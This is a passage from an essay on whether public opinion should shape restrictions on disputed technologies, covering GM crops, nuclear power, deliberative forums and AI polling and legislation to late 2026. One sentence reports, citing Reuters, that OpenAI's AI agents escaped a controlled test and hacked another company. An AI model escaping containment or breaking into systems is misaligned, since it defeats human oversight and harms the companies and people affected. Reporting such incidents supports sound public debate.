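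Cass Sunstein, a law professor, reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that mental shortcuts and the influence of other people lead the public to overestimate some risks, so government should rely on experts who weigh costs against benefits. In his view, democratic governments should respond "to people's values, not to their blunders".

Breyer's case for insulating regulators from public pressure is hard to dismiss, given how badly people estimate the number of deaths from murder and stroke. But he was mostly writing about how much to spend on removing the last traces of a known hazard. Lives saved per dollar is a sensible measure for that, but a less obvious one for deciding whether a country should have nuclear power or patented crops. Insulation also protects officials from correction when they are wrong. Europeans who had lived through BSE had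 some reason not to want their regulators insulated any further.

### Values or blunders?

The best-known reply to Sunstein is *Fear of Democracy* (2005), by Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil. They argued that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their group and its values, a tendency called cultural cognition, so experts who discard lay beliefs as errors also discard the values that produced them. Kahan and his colleagues thought cultural cognition also explained why experts disagree with each other.

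They conceded, however, that their argument could also be used against them. If fights over risk are really fights over whose way of life the law endorses, then basing the law on a dry calculation of costs and benefits may keep the peace because it favours no side. They called this possibly the best defence of Sunstein's programme.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition is itself a form of limited rationality. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and their moral commitments affect what they believe the facts are. Neither influence makes a belief true, and a government can respect people's values without acting on their factual mistakes.

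In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan traced a later experiment back to this dispute. Participants had to say which conclusion a small table of made-up results supported. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control and crime, people who were good with numbers did much better if the right answer suited their politics and hardly better if it did not. So people's errors do not come simply from thinking too little, as Sunstein had supposed, and a public that reasoned harder would not necessarily move towards the experts. But the result also gives Sunstein some support, since people who misread a table because of their politics have still misread it.

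In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions of risk. They admitted some ambivalence about when such beliefs deserve respect, and said they had overstated their case if they seemed to think that every culturally grounded belief deserves it, however wrong.

After that concession the two sides are not far apart. Both could accept that a government ought to do what people would want if they had the facts right, but it is hard to find out what that is. Sunstein's method takes the facts from scientists and infers values from what people will pay to avoid a risk, using evidence such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. This assumes that a price for risk at work also applies to a risk that somebody else imposes, and many people reject the idea of pricing such things at all. In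 surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a public good, many answer zero or an absurd sum, and analysts usually discard those answers, so the method leaves out the people whose values least resemble a market's.

Using people's present demands instead has the opposite fault, because some people would change their minds. If somebody would want a technology banned whatever the facts, the ban needs a justification other than danger. Some opponents of GM crops have one, such as not wanting farmers to depend on a few seed companies. Others may simply dislike what their neighbours eat, which is a poor reason for a law.

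### Who may refuse a risk?

The philosopher David Estlund gave the classic objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that knowing better does not by itself entitle an expert to give orders: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient about an operation but may not perform it on a patient who refuses.

The comparison with the patient supports some restrictions better than others. A patient refuses only for herself, but a ban also binds people who would have accepted the risk. Deciding for everyone is unavoidable with a reactor, since nobody can opt out of the fallout, and partly unavoidable with GM crops, whose pollen can reach the next farm. With food, a label lets each shopper decide, so the right to refuse a risk is a good argument for compulsory labels but a weak one for keeping GM food out of the shops.

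In her 2003 essay *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, objected that official risk assessment starts from a question somebody has already framed. She wanted governments to also ask who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how a society learns from experience. In the GM dispute, regulators had framed the question as one of safety, but many citizens were asking what sort of farming they wanted.

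Some evidence suggests that ordinary people do think about who gains and who loses. For the 2010 Eurobarometer, the European Commission asked people to imagine a referendum on synthetic biology and choose the three things they would most want to know about. Possible risks came first (73%), then the claimed benefits (61%), then who would benefit and who would bear the risks (47%). Only 19% chose social and ethical issues, so the option about fairness drew far more interest than the one labelled as ethics.

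A majority's right to be wrong about facts still has limits. Estlund does not think that a fair procedure is enough, because a coin toss is fair and nobody has a duty to obey one. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because trials are better than chance at finding the truth and because no one can point to a judge whom everybody would have to accept as wiser. On this view, a mistaken restriction can be legitimate only if the process that produced it properly considered the evidence. That rules out a restriction based on a safety problem that a minister invented, but not necessarily one passed by a parliament that heard the scientists and voted against them.

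The EU's 2015 opt-out was an improvement, even for people who think the resulting bans foolish. It let governments give their real reasons for restricting GM crops, and voters could judge them on those reasons.

### When other people pay

Input legitimacy covers only the people who had a say. Scharpf worried that decisions made in one country increasingly affect people in another. His example was the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France although no French voter had approved them. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) argued that economic and legal integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy.

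Decisions about a technology often affect people who have no vote on them. Austrians voted against their own reactor, but the Czech plant at Temelín is about 50 kilometres from their border, and they carried part of its risk without a vote on it. In 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings to try to stop the plant from starting up. Restrictions can also harm people who had no vote on them. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year between 2011 and 2017, mainly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The estimate depends on a model of how the power system would have run without the phase-out. But it is well established that burning coal kills people, that its smoke crosses borders, and that its carbon dioxide affects everyone.

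Europe's choices on GM crops may also have harmed farmers in poor countries. In 2002 Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize, which its president called poison, while millions of its people were short of food. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, in *Starved for Science* (2008), blamed European influence for keeping GM crops out of much of Africa, through aid, campaign groups and fear of losing export markets. How much Europe was to blame is disputed, because African governments had their own doubts and European voters did not decide anything on Africa's behalf. A country that restricts a technology for itself has a better case if it does not press others to do the same.

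Later generations have no vote either, and both sides in the nuclear dispute claim to speak for them. Opponents point to waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and supporters point to the carbon dioxide emissions that reactors avoid. One partial answer is to choose the policy whose mistakes are easier to correct. That often favours restriction, because a parliament can lift a ban but nobody can remove a gene that has spread through wild plants. But restriction can also do harm that is hard to reverse. A country that closes its reactors loses its nuclear engineers too, and patients can die waiting for a treatment.

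Majorities can also burden a minority in their own country. Scharpf thinks majority rule is justified only where the majority takes the minority's welfare into account in its decisions. In practice, this requires some sense of belonging together, as well as courts and constitutional rights for when that fails. Limits on stem cell research fell hardest on the sick, a small group that healthy voters can easily forget even though they sympathise with it. Italy's research ban survived because most voters did not take part in the referendum on it, and a law that survives through indifference has a weaker claim on the minority it harms than one a majority chose.

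### Who do people want to decide?

When asked directly, most Europeans preferred that experts decide rather than the public. The 2010 Eurobarometer asked half its sample who should decide on animal cloning and asked the other half the same questions about synthetic biology. On synthetic biology, 52% of those with an opinion wanted experts to decide on the evidence, and 23% wanted the public to decide on moral grounds. Another 15% wanted experts to decide on moral grounds and 10% wanted the public to decide on the evidence, so two-thirds preferred experts. On animal cloning, the two most common answers were much closer, but a majority still preferred experts.

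On synthetic biology, science graduates were only somewhat more likely than everyone else to choose experts and evidence (62% compared with 51%).

The questions forced a choice, so nobody could answer that experts should decide after listening to the public, which is probably what many people wanted. Some may also have picked whichever side they expected to agree with them. Of those who chose experts and evidence for synthetic biology, 31% thought GM food should be encouraged, compared with 17% of those who chose the public and morality. Yet the other 69% of those who chose experts and evidence did not think GM food should be encouraged, even though experts had cleared it. Either they would have accepted a decision on GM food that they disliked, or they deferred to experts only where they had no strong view of their own. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the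 difference matters because a general willingness to defer to experts is of little use if it disappears whenever a dispute becomes heated.

The researchers concluded that leaving matters to scientists works when people do not find a technology sensitive, but that the public will demand a say when they do.

### Britain asks the public about GM crops

Deliberation is supposed to avoid a choice between an uninformed public and unaccountable experts. Citizens learn about a subject and argue about it before giving their view, which should then be closer to what they would want if they had the facts right. Denmark has done this since the 1980s with consensus conferences, in which a panel of lay people questions experts for three or four days and writes recommendations. The experts correct factual errors before the recommendations go to parliament.

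Britain tried something much larger in the summer of 2003, a public debate called "GM Nation?". The government promised to take the public's views into account, along with its expert advice, before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. According to Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, the debate's stated aim was to inform decisions with the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level". Over about six weeks there were more than 600 meetings around the country, and anyone could attend one or send in a feedback form. The Open University puts the number of forms at about 37,000.

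The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people who already cared about GM crops, so they also set up ten "narrow-but-deep" groups that excluded anyone with much knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, and between meetings its members looked into the subject for themselves.

Just over half the people who returned forms did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. Members of the small groups were less certain and more willing to see possible benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries. By their second meeting they acknowledged more of those benefits but had also become more worried about the risks. The organisers concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject.

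The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. The ten groups had 77 members in total, and among people who came to the public meetings, the effect of engagement could not be separated from their reasons for attending. A survey by members of the evaluation team at the end of the debate found a good deal of ambivalence in the wider public, as well as outright opposition. A government that read only the 37,000 forms would have greatly overestimated the public's hostility to the crops, but it would have been right that few people were eager for them.

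Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, had access behind the scenes. They judged the exercise innovative but found important flaws in it. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) used it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* to show how hard such events are to judge. A House of Commons committee was blunter, calling the debate "an opportunity missed" in its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate*. The committee found that the debate had failed to reach people beyond a self-selecting group with settled views, and that the material meant to inform it (an economic review, a scientific review and the results of the farm trials) had come out too late.

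Holding the public debate before the farm trial results were available undermined it, because people who deliberate without the evidence are not much better informed than people who answer a poll. In March 2004 ministers refused GM beet and oilseed rape and approved a GM maize with conditions, and each decision matched the trial results for that crop. The company withdrew the maize within weeks. The debate had no obvious effect on the decisions, and people who had spent an evening on it could fairly ask what the government's promise had meant.

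Exercises on AI have mostly used a tighter design, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads a balanced briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again, so that researchers can measure what changed. In 2023 Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran one on chatbots, funded by Meta, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants viewed AI somewhat more favourably afterwards. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or behave like a human, provided users know about it. In 2025 the laboratory announced another forum, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal were to take part.

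These forums sampled participants far better than "GM Nation?" did, so campaigners did not fill them. But Jasanoff's complaint applies to them with some force. The 2023 participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, a question that suits a company that has already decided to build one, whereas the British debate included the option of rejecting the technology. Even if discussion makes people more comfortable with a product, that is not evidence that they would have approved of the industry's direction if asked.

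Deliberation can provide useful advice, but it is a poor substitute for a decision. Neither Scharpf's nor Estlund's account of legitimacy requires a special public debate before each law on a disputed technology. An elected parliament that hears the evidence in public already has the authority to decide, which a group of 77 people lacks, however thoughtful they are.

### May a parliament overturn a referendum?

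Arguments about input legitimacy usually give voters the final say, so a parliament that reverses a referendum appears to defy the people it represents. Whether it may legally do so varies widely by jurisdiction. Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory, so parliament could legally have ignored it. In California, the legislature may not repeal a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or the voters agree.

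Italy's Constitutional Court has come closest to a general answer. In June 2011, Italians voted on nuclear power and, on the same day, repealed rules that pushed local councils to open public services to private companies. The government put much the same rules back by decree in August. In 2012 the court struck them down, holding that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed unless the political situation or the facts have changed, but it did not set a number of years.

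The court was sensible not to set a number of years, because what matters is whether voters could reasonably complain about a reversal. They obviously could if it came a few weeks after the vote. Italy's return to nuclear power comes after fifteen years, a new parliament and a gas crisis, so it passes the court's test fairly easily. The case would be more convincing if Italians had voted on it again.

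The electorate also changes over time. When Sweden's parliament allowed new reactors in 2010, nobody under 48 had been old enough to vote in the 1980 referendum. In Austria today, almost everyone under 67 was too young to vote in the 1978 one. As a referendum ages, it becomes a decision that one generation made for another, and its claim to input legitimacy then depends on whether people still agree with it. Austrians still seem to agree with theirs, while Swedes were at least divided by 2010.

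Switzerland largely avoids the problem, because opponents of a new law can force a vote on it. If the Swiss approve the return of nuclear power in February 2027, parliament could not fairly be accused of overruling the voters of 2017. If they reject it, parliament could legally pass the same law again the following year, but its members would have to justify that to the voters who had just rejected it.

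## What does the public want done about AI, and what has it got?

Voters and parliaments have had decades to confirm or undo the laws on nuclear power and GM crops. Laws on AI are a few years old at most, and in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, Congress has passed almost none. Public opinion on AI is much better documented.

The most useful comparison with expert opinion is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It found the experts by listing authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, on subjects from engineering to ethics, and emailing those who lived in the United States.

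| View (US, 2024) | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
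| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |

The gap between the public and AI experts on whether AI will benefit them personally is 52 points, about as wide as the gap on GM food, but on regulation the two groups are only two points apart. According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and only 21% worried more that it would go too far.

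Experts and the public clearly disagree about AI's benefits, but on this evidence the public doesn't want regulation that most experts reject. In this respect AI differs from GM food, which most scientists considered safe, and from nuclear power in 1980, when about 70% of the energy scientists surveyed wanted to develop it rapidly.

Despite this agreement, the public and the experts may want different amounts of regulation. A researcher who wants companies to publish their safety tests and a voter who wants AI stopped would both say that regulation will not go far enough. The results also depend on which experts are asked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like, so the figures describe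 only the people who replied.

There is some evidence that the public is more likely than AI researchers to want slower progress. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about the future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. In 2026 almost two-thirds of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. The gap of around 30 points is only a rough guess, because the researchers came from many countries and answered a different question three years earlier.

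### Slower, but not stopped

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026, carrying the Associated Press report). "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

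These figures seem to be stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

Between the two polls, according to the Reuters report *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company. In September a researcher left Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Neither event visibly changed the share who thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center (2026) also found little change on its longest-running question, with 51% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, 50% in June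 2025 and 52% in June 2026. BSE and the arrival of GM soya seem to have affected European opinion about GM food more than these events affected American opinion about AI.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law against it, so questions about the government are better evidence of a demand for restriction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% too much and 26% about the right amount. The centre repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 adults, most of them the same people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% then said "too little", a rise that could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the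 share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

People who like AI often want more regulation too. In the first Annenberg survey, 7% expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, and 43% of that group thought the government had done too little. In the second, 63% of heavy users thought so, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Familiarity with AI evidently does not remove the wish for rules, so a public education campaign probably wouldn't either.

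Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and fewer want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported this preference for slowing over stopping on 18 September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which questioned 1,277 adults online and ended on 20 September, found that 55% thought slowing AI would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

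The same Quinnipiac poll found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. None of these questions mentioned a downside for the respondents themselves, such as losing a chatbot they use for work. Support for AI restrictions could fall in a real campaign, as support for GM labels did in California.

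### Polls from campaigners

The polls that find the most support for pausing or banning AI come mostly from people who want a pause or a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unrestricted development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields), surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

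The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first. The institute separates these groups for "expert-level" AI, a less powerful kind, where 17% said never and 40% said to halt until it is proven safe. Someone could therefore cite either 17% or 57% as support for stopping it. The pause question also differs from Quinnipiac's, which let people choose a slowdown instead, and in that poll only 30% chose to stop.

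*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in the poll. The least popular proposal was for the federal government to override state AI laws. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports majority support for a bill in Congress that would impose an AI pause and ban superintelligence.

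The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Of those polled, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

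The campaigners' polls agree with the independent ones on whether to slow AI down, but they are less reliable on the choice between a slowdown, a pause and a permanent ban, because they often leave out one of the options. Opposition to superintelligence is also hard to interpret, because few respondents have thought about it for long. Many of them probably formed their view during the interview, as Europeans did about synthetic biology in 2010.

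### How much do people care?

In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These figures overstate how much the issue is on voters' minds, since people readily call a subject urgent when a pollster asks about it. Whether they follow the issue or vote on it is a better test.

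Americans follow the AI debate to some extent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about large AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. GM food never got that much attention from Americans in the 1990s.

There is less sign that AI decides votes. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, about 80% of voters preferred careful to rapid development. But voters disagreed about who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A voter who wants AI regulated but trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for that.

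Voters may care more about jobs than about extinction. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities also expect AI to put their personal information at risk. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

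### Opinion outside the United States

Britons also want tighter rules than they have. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a survey of 1,928 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute in late 2025. Parker works for the institute, which favours stronger regulation. In the survey, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Almost three-quarters wanted to restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds despite their economic benefits, and only 38% thought keeping up with other countries was worth lighter rules. People tend to agree with survey statements, so 89% is probably too high, but the 38% shows that respondents did not agree with everything.

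Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Parker points out that eighteen months after winning, it had not proposed a bill. The technology secretary had ruled out a comprehensive law and preferred to deal with areas one by one.

In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share in any country surveyed. The median was 34%, and the share in South Korea was only 16%. South Koreans use AI a great deal, so wariness of it is not simply a reaction to using it. In the median country, most people trusted their own government to regulate AI, but Americans were much less confident in theirs.

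### Experts and leaders on both sides

Most scientists told the public not to worry during the disputes over GM crops and nuclear power, but many leading AI researchers are warning the public about AI. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Reuters report. The median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind today's systems, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

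Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has repeatedly dismissed such fears. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades, and that drastic limits would do more harm than good. A poll of experts cannot settle who is right, partly because nobody has data on how a superintelligent system behaves, whereas engineers could use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a reactor's pumps would fail.

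People in power also disagree about whether to slow AI down. Fortune reports that by October 2026, leaders of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

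Industries rarely ask governments to slow them down, and a company that does may have several reasons. Its leaders may believe the danger is real. They may also want rules that bind their rivals, since no company wants to slow down alone, or rules that smaller firms cannot afford to follow. The seed companies of the 1990s did not ask to be slowed down. Because some AI companies have, a restriction on frontier AI would not clearly be a victory of the public over experts or industry.

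### What Congress has and hasn't passed

The United States has no federal law that restricts frontier AI. Congress did pass a narrow law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act is an exception to Mousicos's claim that Congress had passed no AI laws at all by 30 October 2026.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status, December 2026 |
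|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause AI development and ban superintelligence | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Require the regulator's approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms | Discussion draft |
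| Take It Down Act | Punish publication of intimate images without consent | Federal law |
| California's frontier AI law | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | State law, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | State law, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois therapy law | Ban AI systems from providing therapy | State law, in force |

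*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares four proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill is closest to what campaigners ask for, while the other three are closer to what independent polls show most people want. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government test models and block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

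In the midterm elections of November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's analysis concluded that AI did not seem to have decided many races, apart from some local ones and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well.

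If Trump vetoed an AI law, Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him, which supporters of stem cell research failed to reach in 2006. Trump could still sign a narrower law, particularly if Republicans in Congress or the AI companies asked him to.

### The states and the attempt to override them

States have done more than Congress, but their laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have required developers to test large models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies and some prominent AI researchers objected. A year later he signed a milder law, which is now in force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and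 those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not limit the pace of development or require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

The Illinois law of August 2025 is much closer to a ban. A therapist there may use AI for paperwork but may not let it treat patients. The law passed easily and, like the European halt on GM crops, took away something that few people yet relied on.

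Opponents of state AI laws have tried repeatedly to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it along with Democrats, so senators could not easily present it as a defence of business against the left.

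After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. None of the three proposals for a federal regulator would override stronger state laws, so overriding them would probably take a different bill, like the one that ended Vermont's GM labels.

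### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, has grown faster than any other demand in these polls. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. The shift was just as large among the 1,241 people interviewed in both surveys, so it did not come from a change in the sample.

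Measured opposition to AI data centres depends on the question asked. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), from a conservative news site, reports a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose that spring, and this probably explains most of the difference between the two polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

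Local governments have turned this opposition into restrictions. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, halted applications for new data centres for a year, and the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project after residents packed its meetings. Many counties and towns have since adopted moratoriums. Statewide limits are harder to get. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

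Local opponents of data centers have an advantage that campaigners against AI models lack. A developer needs land, a permit and an electricity connection, and a council can withhold the permit. In most of the United States, a company needs nobody's permission to release a new model. Europe and America differed over GM food in much the same way.

A local moratorium is a weak limit on AI, because the company can build in the next county or another state. Many opponents would be satisfied if it did, since they object to the bills and the water use. But if enough places refused, the shortage of sites would slow the industry, whether or not anyone intended it.

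### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU passed the world's most comprehensive AI law in 2024 and began loosening it before most of it applied. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026.

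In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements as part of a package to simplify digital law because, it said, the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Industry had lobbied for a delay, several governments wanted one, and the American government had criticised the EU's digital rules. In May 2026 Parliament and the national governments agreed to postpone the requirements until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The change became law that summer.

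There is no sign that voters asked for the sixteen-month delay to rules in the EU's AI Act. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. But the public had not driven the original law either. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people had used a capable chatbot, and officials, experts and campaign groups did most of the work on it. Few voters would have noticed a delay to rules they had never heard of.

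The same deal added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created large numbers of such images of women and children, to widespread disgust. The public understood this ban, unlike the rules that the deal relaxed. Lawmakers left the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, largely unchanged.

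### Police facial recognition

American limits on facial recognition predate the current argument about AI, and some have already ended. The software compares a face from a camera with a database of photographs. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Civil liberties groups used findings like these to argue that police using the software would arrest innocent Black people, which later happened several times.

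In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, many of them after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Activists and sympathetic councillors led these campaigns with support from some technical experts, but most of the public was not asking for a ban. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure.

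Several governments loosened or dropped limits on police use of facial recognition when violent crime rose and police asked for the tool back. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, but in 2022 the state replaced that law with one that allowed many uses. California let a three-year ban on the software in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted 4 to 2 to allow it in investigations of violent crime.

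The New Orleans council kept some limits, including a requirement that trained examiners check each possible match. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, which the city's rules did not allow.

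## Would AI restrictions driven by the public hold?

In 2023, when small groups began demonstrating for a pause in AI development, several writers searched the history of other technologies for evidence that a pause could work. Some doubted that anyone could hold AI back, and others worried that a pause would never end.

The doubters could cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread eventually. Harrison replied that this can take a long time, since by Suleyman's own account the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727. He also thought AI was better compared with technologies that had similar backers and raised similar fears, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power and GM crops. Individual tinkerers developed most general-purpose technologies,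 whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI while governments compete over it.

In a separate study of the GM protests, Harrison concluded that campaigners do not need mass marches. He found no demonstration against GM food in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands. The GM campaigners had trigger events, such as BSE and the arrival of GM soya, and allies in government. Campaigners for an AI pause had neither in 2023, so he thought they were unlikely to win one soon.

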